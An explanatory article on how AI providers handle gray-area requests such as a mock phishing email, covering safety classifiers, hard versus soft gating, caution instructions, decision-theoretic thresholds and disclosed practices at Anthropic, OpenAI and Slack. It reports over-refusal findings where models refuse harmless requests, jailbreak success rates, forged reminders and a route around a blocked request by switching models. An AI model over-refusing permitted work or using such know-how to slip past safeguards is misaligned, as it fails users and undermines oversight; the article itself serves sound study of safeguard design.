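# Gray-area queries and caution instructions: refusing, answering with care, or adding guidance to a model's prompt

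## What a gray-area query is and how a system can respond to one

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, write rules about what their models may help with. Most requests are clearly allowed or clearly forbidden. For example, a model should answer a question about tax deadlines and refuse to plan a poisoning. Neither treatment suits a gray-area query, which is a request whose text fits both a harmless and a harmful purpose, or whose answer is partly safe and partly dangerous.

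Besides answering or refusing a gray-area query, a provider can train the main model (the model that writes the answer the user reads) to give only part of what the user wants, or pass the query to a weaker model. It can also add a caution instruction, a short instruction in the main model's input to take care with the request. Much of the appeal of caution instructions is that they are easy to write and a provider can change them in an afternoon, but whether they improve answers has to be tested.

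A manager might type, "Write a phishing email that looks like it comes from our payroll department. It's for staff training." A phishing email impersonates a trusted sender to get the reader to click a link or give up a password. Many companies send mock ones to their employees to see who clicks, but criminals want the same text. According to Reuters' *Anthropic thwarts hacker attempts to misuse Claude AI for cybercrime* (2025), Anthropic caught hackers trying to have Claude draft tailored phishing emails. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the company's public rulebook for its models, gives a similar example in which a security firm wants phishing emails to train its detection software, but scammers could use the same output.

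### Where the gray comes from

The payroll request is gray partly because its text doesn't show the sender's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, sorts prompts by their text alone into benign, dual-use and malicious. Dual-use prompts seem legitimate but are possibly harmful, depending on operational detail. The paper acknowledges that the sorting is somewhat subjective and that its sorter tends to label prompts "malicious". *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, judges each query together with a scenario that describes the situation behind it. The scenario makes intent easier to determine, but a deployed model rarely has one.

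A system can consider the user's stated purpose, but this is limited evidence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from people who defend computer systems and found that models refused prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload" at 2.72 times the rate of neutral ones. Saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side in a security exercise) raised the refusal rate further, perhaps because models treat the justification as a trick. There is some reason for such caution. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says he is testing his own website and asks how to make login attempts appear to come from many addresses, which would get around a limit on repeated attempts. The research team's security experts classed the request as high-risk and marked it for refusal despite his stated purpose.

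Better evidence of intent has to come from outside the conversation. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, individuals show government photo ID and organizations supply their registration details before the company loosens its safeguards for security work. Anthropic tells approved users that the safeguards may still block permitted tasks.

Even when a provider knows who the user is, an answer can contain some parts that are safe to give and others that are not. A good training email needs false urgency and a slightly wrong sender address, since staff must learn to notice those. A working attack also needs wording that gets past spam filters and a fake login page that captures passwords. A provider could reasonably help with the training email but withhold these additional parts, even from an honest manager, because anyone who later got hold of a finished attack kit could use it. Anthropic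 describes a similar distinction in its account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026. The safeguards let the model find many ordinary software vulnerabilities but block the automatic generation of exploits, the code that attacks them.

The same account shows that a detailed rule can leave a case unresolved. It lists "security awareness training" as benign and phishing to deliver malware as prohibited. Social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information) without malware is outside the scope of these safeguards, though other safeguards may catch it. A mock payroll email with a harmless tracking link partly fits each of these categories but doesn't clearly belong to any of them.

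OpenAI (2025) says in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its overarching goals are "too broad to dictate specific actions" when they conflict, and its more specific rules also leave room for dispute. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them as non-compliant, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the principles rather than to mistakes. The test cases deliberately set values against each other, so ordinary traffic should produce less disagreement. Newer judges may also do better, but more careful reading cannot settle cases that the spec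 has no rule for.

Identity checks help when the user's intent is unclear, and splitting the answer helps with mixed content. If the existing rule doesn't settle how to handle a query, the provider must either write a better rule or leave the decision to the model.

### From message to answer

When the manager presses enter, the main model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far, and the new request, in that order. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the provider or from the developer who built the application.

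A classifier, which is either a separate model or a probe on the main model's internal states, may also score a request or an answer for a type of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as versions of Claude that are prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several of these classifiers can run at once alongside the main conversation. For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content, which allowed recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They then had Claude generate large numbers of example prompts and answers of both kinds to train the input and output classifiers.

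Suppose the classifier gives the payroll request a score of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the provider has set the threshold at 0.5, the system flags the request. If the threshold is 0.8, the system lets it pass. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier flags. Anthropic says it blocks a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests out of caution, and that it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

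*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several public classifiers on its own collection of prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 3 correctly labeled 96.1% of the harmful prompts but only 57.1% of the harmless ones, while IBM's Granite Guardian correctly labeled 89.1% and 92.1%. If Granite Guardian kept those rates on real traffic in which one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of a million requests it would flag about 890 harmful ones and about 79,000 harmless ones. Nearly 99% of the flagged requests would be harmless. A provider's own classifiers may be far more accurate, and test prompts don't represent real traffic well. But as long as harmful requests are rare, even a modest error rate means that the way a system treats flagged requests mostly affects innocent users.

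What the system does after a flag is the choice between hard and soft gating. Under hard gating, it blocks the request and returns a fixed refusal. Under soft gating, the request still reaches the main model, with a caution instruction attached. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, *x* is the request, *c* the classifier's risk label, *e* its explanation, *f* the main model and *y* the answer. For a flagged request:

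- hard gating: *y* = Reject(*c*)
- soft gating: *y* = *f*([Risk = *c*; Explanation = *e*] ∥ *x*), where ∥ joins two pieces of text

The main model *f* does not appear in the first line. In the second, it writes every response, and it may refuse, answer in part or answer in full. How well a soft gate works therefore depends on how the main model responds to the advice. Huang and colleagues prove that, for requests that call for refusal, the added risk of a soft gate over a hard gate is at most the chance that the main model gives a forbidden answer despite the warning. To save time, the main model can start its answer while the classifier is still reading, then start over with the advice attached if the classifier flags the request.

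A system can run further checks before the user sees anything. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a response may pause for an automated check and then either continue or not appear. OpenAI adds that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the user broke a rule.

### What the manager could receive

The same request can end in quite different ways.

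| Response | What it looks like for the payroll email |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | The model writes a convincing email from "Payroll" that asks staff to confirm their bank details by 5 p.m., with a space for the training link. |
| Refusal | The manager reads "I can't help with phishing emails" and nothing more. |
| Partial answer | The model writes the email and a sheet on the warning signs in it. It leaves out the fake login page and any advice on spam filters. |
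| Answer under a caution instruction | The main model first reads a line such as "This request may involve phishing; support genuine training and give nothing that would help an attack on real targets." The manager sees only the result, perhaps an email with an invented company name and a reminder to get the drill approved. |
| Fallback | A different, usually less capable, model writes the email, which may come out clumsier. |
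| Help banner | The answer stays as it was. Beside it the page shows a link to official guidance on phishing. |

A model can also ask who will receive the email and who approved the exercise. The grading prompt in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) lists asking a clarifying question without refusing as one way to respond to an ambiguous request. Asking works best when the user's intent is unclear, though a scammer can give answers as convincing as a manager's.

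Most of these options already exist in products. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Graham Helton describes running into a hard gate in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He reports that the fixed message named the restriction, linked to the verification program and included a command for switching to an older model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an automatic fallback in which monitors send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic put a banner in Claude's chat application that pointed to voting information, after testing when Claude might give outdated answers. A banner adds a better source but doesn't make the answer beside it less harmful.

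Unlike the refusals and partial answers in the table, which go to the user, a caution instruction goes to the model. The same instruction can produce a full answer from one model and a refusal from another, so a study that reports only that a system "used a caution" omits the result. Counting refusals is not enough either. Yang and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: refusal, "bounded" help that withholds operational detail, full compliance, and blocks by the provider in which no model wrote anything. To the user, a block can look much like a refusal.

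When Yang and colleagues put 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests directly to eight models, the models fully complied in 301 of 400 cases (75.3%). The requests came from a public question-and-answer site and are probably tamer than what attackers send. Even so, models seem to usually answer ambiguous cybersecurity requests plainly when they have no caution instruction, so adding one could spoil good answers as easily as prevent bad ones.

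### Cautions in every conversation and cautions that a classifier triggers

A provider can write "take care with requests about phishing" into the system prompt for all users. It can also add the line only when a classifier flags a query, which Anthropic calls response steering. Experiments on these two approaches test different things, even if the wording is identical.

Testing an always-present instruction shows how its wording changes the model's behavior across all requests, including ordinary ones such as help with a spreadsheet. If the wording makes the model too cautious, it affects every user. A triggered instruction is added only to flagged requests, so its results depend on the classifier's mistakes as well as on the wording. Because it appears only after a flag, it also amounts to an accusation against that particular user, which the main model may treat as proof. Heavy over-refusal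 under an always-present instruction therefore doesn't show that a triggered one would fail, since most harmless requests would never receive it. Good results may not transfer either, because a model that handles a constant reminder sensibly may still overreact to a specific warning.

Text placed before a request can change how often a model complies. Yang and colleagues inserted a fabricated history in which the assistant had already refused the same request twice. Compliance on ambiguous requests fell from 75.3% to 57.8%, while benign requests still got full help in 397 of 400 cases. A fabricated history of acceptance raised compliance on the ambiguous requests to 81.0%. This is only indirect evidence about caution instructions, because an earlier refusal is not an instruction to be careful. Compliance on benign requests did drop, from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200, after a different kind of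 dialogue that worked through the task in steps. Still, responses to gray-area queries seem easier to change than responses to clear ones, which gives some hope that caution instructions can work but is also a reason to test them on harmless requests.

### Two tests of success

A safeguard should reduce the harmful help a model gives without making it less helpful on harmless requests. Both need to be tested, because a model can easily pass the first test by refusing everything and the second by answering everything.

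The first test has to include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The second checks for over-refusal, which is refusing a request that the model should have answered. Over-refusal is different from a false positive, which is an error by the classifier. A false positive always causes an over-refusal under hard gating, but under soft gating it does so only if the main model also refuses. The main model can also over-refuse without a classifier.

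Anthropic's work on hard gating shows why both the jailbreak success rate and the refusal rate on harmless queries matter. An early prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts to find one jailbreak that would work on all ten forbidden questions, but it refused too many harmless queries to be practical. Anthropic tested a later version on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

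Those figures come from prompts that people could label as attacks or as ordinary use. Gray-area queries are hard to label that way, so graders have to look at the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* scores each answer as safe or unsafe, then scores helpfulness only for the safe ones, and reports the results separately for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts. Unsafe answers therefore get no credit for being helpful. But two models' helpfulness averages can cover different sets of prompts, so each average has to be read together with the model's safety score.

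For the payroll email, both tests apply to the same text. If a manager and a scammer type the same sentence and the system knows nothing else about them, both get the same answer, or at least the same probability of each answer. The system can then pass both tests only if its reply is more useful for running a drill than for committing fraud.

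## Theory: when a third option is better than blocking or answering

Adding a caution instruction to the payroll request risks a small amount of two errors, because a scammer may still get some help and an honest manager may get a worse email. Whether this is better than blocking or answering outright depends on how likely the request is to be harmful and how bad each error would be. The mathematics for such choices goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which deals with classifiers that can leave an input unclassified.

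### Chow's rule and later versions of it

A machine that sorts letters by their handwritten postcodes can pass difficult ones to a clerk. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, describe Chow's rule for choosing which ones to pass on. The machine estimates the probability of each possible reading and passes the letter on if the highest probability falls below a threshold. That probability is the chance that the machine's best guess is right, so the clerk gets the letters the machine would most often misread. Engineers call this a "reject option", where "reject" means leaving a letter unclassified rather than refusing a user's request.

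Suppose a misread postcode costs 1 and the clerk costs *c*. With only two possible readings, the machine should decline and call the clerk whenever the probability of either reading is between *c* and 1 − *c* (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If *c* is 0.2, the machine decides when it is more than 80% sure and otherwise calls the clerk. If *c* is above 0.5, it should never call the clerk, because a blind guess costs only 0.5 on average.

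In this simple form, both mistakes are equally bad, but helping a scammer may be far worse than refusing a manager. The clerk also costs the same for every letter, while the downside of a cautious answer depends on the sender. Such an answer does some harm if the sender is a scammer, and gives less help than a full answer if the sender is a manager.

Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, use a more general scheme that assigns a separate loss to each combination of action and true state. In their example, an investor can put money into an oilfield, leave it alone or pay for further study. Each of eight types of field has its own two thresholds on the chance of oil, which separate the three actions. At a 35% chance of oil, the investor should invest in two of the types, study three and leave three alone. *The therapeutic threshold in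 clinical decision-making for TB* describes a similar pair of thresholds, due to Pauker and Kassirer, for doctors who suspect tuberculosis. If the chance of disease falls between them, the doctor should order another test before ruling the disease in or out.

The investor and the doctor use the middle option to gather information before committing. A caution instruction gathers none, because the main model writes its answer straight away. Asking the user a question is closer to the doctor's test. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) builds such a question into a gate for robots that run on language models. The gate can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Derner set penalties of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot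 should act when the chance that it is clear is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuse when it is below 40%, and ask in between.

### When caution costs least

The same reasoning applies to a caution instruction. The derivation and numbers below are an illustration, not a published result, although the two limits are a special case of Liu and colleagues' formulas.

Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of helping with a harmful request and *B* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Under caution, a fraction *r* of the harm remains, and the harmless user loses a fraction *d* of the benefit. Assume for now that a refusal prevents all of the harm. The expected costs are:

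- answer: *pH*
- refuse: (1 − *p*)*B*
- caution: *prH* + (1 − *p*)*dB*

Caution costs less than answering when *prH* + (1 − *p*)*dB* < *pH*. Collecting the harm on one side gives (1 − *p*)*dB* < *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. Caution costs less than refusing when *prH* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*B*. Dividing each inequality by (1 − *p*) turns it into a limit on *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that the request is harmful:

*dB* / ((1 − *r*)*H*) < *p*/(1 − *p*) < (1 − *d*)*B* / (*rH*)

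The system should answer plainly below this band and refuse above it. The band exists only if its lower limit is smaller than its upper limit. *B* and *H* cancel from that comparison, leaving *dr* < (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*), which simplifies to *r* + *d* < 1.

In words, caution must remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. A system that refused half of its flagged requests at random would leave half of the harm and lose half of the benefit, so *r* + *d* would be 1, and any other random refusal rate gives the same sum. A caution instruction with a sum above 1 is therefore worse than refusing at random.

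If *H* = 100 and *B* = 1, helping with one harmful request is as bad as refusing 100 harmless ones. In that case, with *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2, caution is best when *p* is between about 0.3% and 2.6%. With *r* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5, the lower limit (1.2%) is above the upper limit (0.8%), so caution is never best. The table gives the expected loss from 1,000 requests.

| Chance that a request is harmful | Answer | Refuse | Caution, *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2 | Caution, *r* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.5 |
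|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 230 | 560 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 498 | 1,095 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 950 | 1,690 | 3,475 |

A caution can help most near 1%, where answering and refusing have about the same expected loss. The better caution halves that loss, while the worse one increases it above that of either alternative. These values of *r* and *d* are invented, and measuring real ones requires experiments on triggered cautions.

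Flagged requests could plausibly fall inside the band. If one request in a thousand is harmful, about 1.1% of the requests flagged at Granite Guardian's error rates are harmful. Over a million requests, the total loss, including from attacks that the classifier misses, is 100,000 for answering plainly, about 90,000 for hard gating, and about 53,000 for soft gating with the better caution. But if one request in a hundred is harmful, *p* among flagged requests rises to about 10%, and the system should refuse them. With the same classifier, a soft gate can therefore be better in a product that attackers seldom use, and a hard gate in one that attracts them.

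### Scores, persistent users and unequal harms

The calculation needs a probability, and a classifier's score can serve as one only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 2% of requests with a score of 0.02 are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes that guards built on language models generate a verdict as text and do not directly output the probability of each class. A provider has to work out *p* from the verdicts and how common attacks are in its own traffic.

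Small errors in estimating *p* matter because the band in the example lies entirely below 3%. If the system estimates *p* at 1% when it is really 5%, it chooses caution, and the loss is 1,690 per thousand requests, compared with 950 for refusing. A classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" gives every flagged request the same *p*, so the system can't refuse the worst ones and answer the rest with care.

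Chow's rule has the same weakness. Fumera and colleagues show that it stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class. When they classified images of English farmland by crop or ground cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold that declined the same share of cases. But they chose the thresholds on the test data, so the gain on new images may be smaller. A provider whose phishing and biology scores mean different things can still use the idea by setting a threshold for each.

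Calibration also tends to get worse when the inputs change. Derner cites a finding that corrections fitted in one domain made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to another. In Derner's own tests, a gate fitted on household instructions had significantly lower decision loss than three simpler methods in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 when applied unchanged to a production cell and a mobile robot. Its loss was never significantly higher, and it approved none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The tests covered only the text decisions of three small models, and each decision took eleven generations, compared with one for a plain prompt.

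Derner also tried a gate that relied only on a vote among ten sampled answers. For two of six model configurations, the vote gave too coarse an estimate for even a good cost table to help, and the gate never carried out a clear instruction. Votes were often unanimous, and every unanimous vote led to the same estimate, which was below the threshold for acting in those configurations.

The formula treats *p*, *r* and *d* as fixed, but users also adapt. A scammer who gets half an answer can rephrase the request and try again. Suppose *r* = 0.3 means that each attempt has a 30% chance of producing the full harmful answer, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of getting that answer rises to about 66% after three attempts and 83% after five. If this chance replaces *r* and *d* stays at 0.2, *r* + *d* passes 1 at the fifth attempt and the band disappears. A test that sends each harmful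 request only once therefore makes a caution look safer than it is against a persistent user. Derner's cost table allows for this by including a penalty for a question about an unsafe instruction, because a person who insists may still get the robot to act.

Persistent users get past hard blocks too, so assuming that a refusal prevents all the harm makes refusing look better than it is. If a share *s* of the harm still occurs after a refusal, the condition for caution becomes *r* + *d* < 1 + *sd*, which is slightly easier to meet.

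The single value *H* covers harms of very different severity. If *H* were a million times *B*, the better caution would be the best option only if about 0.3 to 2.7 senders in a million meant harm. Almost any real suspicion would then justify a refusal. If *H* were only a tenth of *B*, the plain answer would be best until *p* reached about 74%.

Severity also affects *r*, because *r* is the share of harm that remains, not the share of harmful answers. A caution that stops 70 of 100 harmful answers seems to have an *r* of 0.3. But if the other 30 answers account for 90% of the harm, *r* is 0.9, and with *d* at 0.2 the caution is worse than a coin toss between blocking and answering. To measure *r*, an experiment has to grade how dangerous the answers were as well as count how often the model complied.

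### What a flag adds when the main model already reads the request

Under soft gating the main model sees the request itself, so a flag improves the answer only if it adds something to the model's own reading. Suppose a classifier sees nothing but the text *x* and returns a label *c*(*x*). Someone who had read *x* perfectly would learn nothing from the label:

P(harmful | *x*, *c*(*x*)) = P(harmful | *x*)

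The main model has already read the word "phishing" in the payroll request, so a second program's flag for that word adds no evidence. If the model treats the flag as new evidence, it counts the word twice. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Granite Guardian flagged harmful prompts about 11 times as often as harmless ones. If the text alone gives the payroll request a 1% chance of being harmful, multiplying the odds by 11 raises that to about 10%. In the example above, this increase would turn a careful answer into a refusal, even though the model has learned nothing new about the manager.

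Account history adds information that the main model can't get from the message. Suppose scammers' accounts are 20 times as likely as managers' accounts to carry an earlier fraud warning. For an account with a warning, *p* then rises from 1% to about 17%, and a refusal makes sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives a related reason for Claude to follow the company's more specific guidelines: Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal.

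A classifier with specialized training may also interpret the same text more accurately than the main model does. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones, so a model that refuses more is not reliably safer. Many of the mistaken refusals concerned persuasion, political disagreement or other sensitive subjects, which suggests that the models reacted to surface signs of risk rather than reasoning about intent. Llama-3-8B, a small model, declined to build a website because it would feature "debatable content". A classifier trained on pairs such as mustard and mustard gas might avoid such errors. If it reacts to the same surface signs, however, it will wrongly flag the same requests and make the main model more confident in its mistakes.

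Training the classifier separately has another drawback. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field that grew out of Chow's work, discusses filters that decide whether an input reaches a model. These filters share no information with the model. Such a filter is easy to add to an existing system, and it is clear why the system rejected an input. But it often performs worse than a design that uses the model's own output, because it cannot make full use of the model's mistakes. A safety classifier that learns only which requests are harmful has this limitation. Many of the requests it flags will be ones that the main model would have refused anyway, and it is not trained specifically to catch the ones that the main model mishandles.

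Hendrickx and colleagues add that engineers typically use separate filters to catch inputs unlike the training data, which can include inputs built to mislead. On that view, a separate classifier should help more with unusual jailbreaks than with gray-area queries. The payroll request is hard to judge because it is ordinary text that both managers and scammers write.

A flag can also help without changing *p*, if the attached instruction changes how the main model weighs the two errors. A model that behaves as though *H* were 10 when the provider puts it at 100 answers too freely, and an instruction could correct this. The evidence that models respond well to stated penalties is weak. In one of three earlier studies that Derner summarizes, stating the penalties left the models' willingness to abstain almost unchanged. In another, it moved their willingness toward the best level, but still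 left it far off. In the third, a stated penalty ratio worked mainly for models that reason before they answer. In every household comparison, Derner's gate, which calculates the decision outside the language model, also incurred a lower penalty than a prompt that stated the penalties.

Those results concern abstaining, escalating and robot commands, so they are only indirect evidence about partial answers. An instruction such as "help with the drill but leave out the login page" is easier for a model to follow than a cost ratio, because the provider has already weighed the tradeoff. But the provider can put that instruction in the system prompt for every conversation. A classifier is needed only if the instruction would cause harm in other conversations, or if there are too many such instructions to include.

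### Imagining everyone who might send the message

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. This exercise amounts to estimating *p* from the text. They argue that because so many people write to Claude, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

If 1,000 people ask Claude which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or want to stay safe. The information is easy to find, so answering gives the few who mean harm little extra help, and assuming malice would insult the rest. Claude can therefore probably say which chemicals to keep apart and why. It should be more hesitant if someone asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home.

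With the example values used above, caution would be best if between about 3 and 26 of the 1,000 senders meant harm. Askell and colleagues set no such numbers for ordinary cases, but the share of ill-meaning senders they would accept also varies with the severity of the harm, as in the formula. They say Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others, but can carry out other tasks even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high. They add that thinking in terms of policies can help when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. It also affects tone, since a Claude that declines a nearly always harmless request can acknowledge that this user is probably not malicious.

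The constitution does not reduce the choice to expected cost, though. Askell and colleagues write that giving the step-by-step instructions without hesitation would be out of line with Claude's character even if the user could find them elsewhere, and the formula has no term for this. They also write that Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defense, because Anthropic and the developers who build on Claude can have their own safeguards. That is less reassuring under a soft gate, where the system has already run its classifier and left the decision to the main model. The flag has no effect if the main model then answers freely because it is relying on other safeguards.

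The exercise also helps judge whether a flag should change the response. If the account has a fraud warning, the model should imagine 1,000 people with fraud warnings who might ask for a payroll phishing email. More of them are scammers than in the original group, so the best response may change. If the flag comes only from the words of the request, a model that has read those words well should imagine the same 1,000 people as before and give the same answer.

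## What providers say their deployed systems do

Providers disclose only part of what triggers a flag in their deployed systems and what information the flag passes to the main model. Anthropic has described caution instructions in some detail. OpenAI mostly moves risky conversations to a different model, while the messaging company Slack says it may block or modify a request.

### Anthropic's reminders

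Anthropic's August 2025 post on its safeguards gives one example of response steering. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, the system can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt. Anthropic says there is only "a narrow set of cases" in which it stops Claude from responding at all. By that description, a flagged payroll request would normally still reach Claude. The post doesn't include the text of an added instruction, the score that triggers one or any measurement of its effect.

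Anthropic's *System Prompts* reproduces the instructions that Claude reads in the company's apps. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, lists six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send to Claude: an image reminder, a cyber warning, a system warning, an ethics reminder, an "ip" reminder (presumably for intellectual property) and a long-conversation reminder. Anthropic sends one when a message triggers a classifier or when some other condition holds. Anthropic explains only the long-conversation reminder, which drew complaints from users. This reminder is added to the end of the user's message and is meant to help Claude remember its instructions over a long exchange. Claude should follow it if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

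Anthropic also tells Claude that it will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. Users can end their own messages with text that claims to come from Anthropic, but if that text loosens the restrictions, Claude can dismiss it without working out who wrote it. A forged reminder that asks for extra caution mostly makes Claude less helpful to the user who forged it.

The drawback is that Anthropic can't use a reminder to make up for a false positive. Even if the company knows that the payroll manager runs security training at a bank, it can't send Claude a reminder to relax the rules for him. Anthropic instead gives approved customers a different model. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organizations that have passed one of its verification programs. It shares its underlying model with the public Claude Fable 5.2, which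 has additional safety measures for biology and cybersecurity.

The list of reminders has not changed in the newest prompts. The same six appear in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), both updated on 9 November, and in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September. (The titles are Indonesian and German, but the prompts are in English.)

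However, the text around the list has changed. The November prompt for Opus 4.7 has a passage before the refusal rules that wasn't there in April. According to this passage, Claude "defaults to helping" and declines only when its help would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. Opus 5 has had the same passage since its July prompt, which Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces, but the Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't have it. Opus 4.7 now receives any cyber warning alongside a standing instruction that favors helping, so repeating a spring test of that warning might give a different result today, even if Anthropic hasn't changed the warning.

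The advice about forged text also differs between models. In April, Anthropic told Opus 4.7 to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message if it encouraged Claude to act against its values. The prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 advise caution about tagged text in user messages in general, "especially" if it conflicts with Claude's values. But the genuine long-conversation reminder also arrives at the end of the user's message, so a model that follows the broader advice could doubt real reminders.

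None of these prompts includes the text of the reminders. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks changes to the prompts, found in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that they also leave out other text that Claude reads. He asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which its published prompt doesn't mention. Claude described the tool's rules and said they came from a separate block of instructions, one of several that the system adds depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own input can be wrong, but Willison took this one as evidence that Anthropic leaves crucial portions unpublished. He also notes that the company doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its tool for office tasks. Anthropic says its updates to the published prompts don't apply to the API, the interface that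 developers use to build products on Claude.

Some of the published text is a caution instruction that applies to every conversation. All of these prompts tell Claude that shorter replies are safer if a conversation "feels risky or off". They also forbid work on malicious code, including "spoof websites", even for a purpose such as education, and let Claude explain that claude.ai has this restriction. This rules out the fake login page in the payroll request, even for an honest trainer. The rule doesn't mention phishing emails, so a triggered cyber warning could still change how Claude handles the email.

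### OpenAI's routing and Slack's filters

OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those where the system detects signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they apply safety guidelines more consistently.

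For cybersecurity, the company routes requests in the opposite direction, from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. The two policies are consistent because a more capable model is less likely to give a careless answer to someone in distress, but would give a hacker more effective help.

OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations later that September. Some subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. They complained that they weren't getting the model they were paying for, that OpenAI had switched it without telling them, and that the company was treating adults like children. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system routes one message at a time and that the switch is temporary. He also said that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask, but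 users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask.

Slack says it may "modify or block" requests and generated content that don't pass its safety checks. It also includes safety instructions in its prompts, in addition to the underlying models' own safeguards. In most cases, the user gets an AI-generated reply that suggests a safer direction. If someone asks Slackbot, the company's assistant, who their most unproductive colleague is, Slackbot replies that it can't answer and may suggest a different question.

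Slack also lets its customers adjust the filters. The default setting is meant to block attacks on the prompt, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. The "Maximum" setting adds the profiling of employees, and "None" removes the content filters but keeps the other protections. Slack says some customers have internal policies or regional regulations to follow, while others need to stop the filters from blocking legitimate work, such as searches for security information. It doesn't say what a modified request looks like or how often it modifies one.

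### The design choices

The table compares what the three companies disclose about these systems.

| Choice | Anthropic's reminders | OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations | Slack's guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A classifier or some other condition | Signs of acute distress, for example | A failed safety check |
| What is the threshold? | Not stated | Not stated | Administrators choose a filter level |
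| What changes? | The system prompt or the end of the user's message | The model that answers | The request or the generated content |
| What is the wording? | Only the names are public | No added note described | Not stated |
| How long does it last? | Not stated | One message at a time | Not stated |
| Does the model learn that the flag may be wrong? | Not stated, but Claude may ignore an irrelevant long-conversation reminder | Not stated | Not stated |
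| Does the user learn about it? | Not stated | If the user asks | Usually, through an AI-generated reply |

Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries for signs of misuse across an account. It says its responses to account-level violations include warnings and, in severe cases, termination. A suspicious pattern in an account takes time to appear, while a classifier that reads the message can act before the first answer. But the account's history can give the main model information that the message doesn't contain, so a caution instruction could add the most when it draws on that history. Anthropic's post doesn't say whether Claude ever receives this information as a caution instruction.

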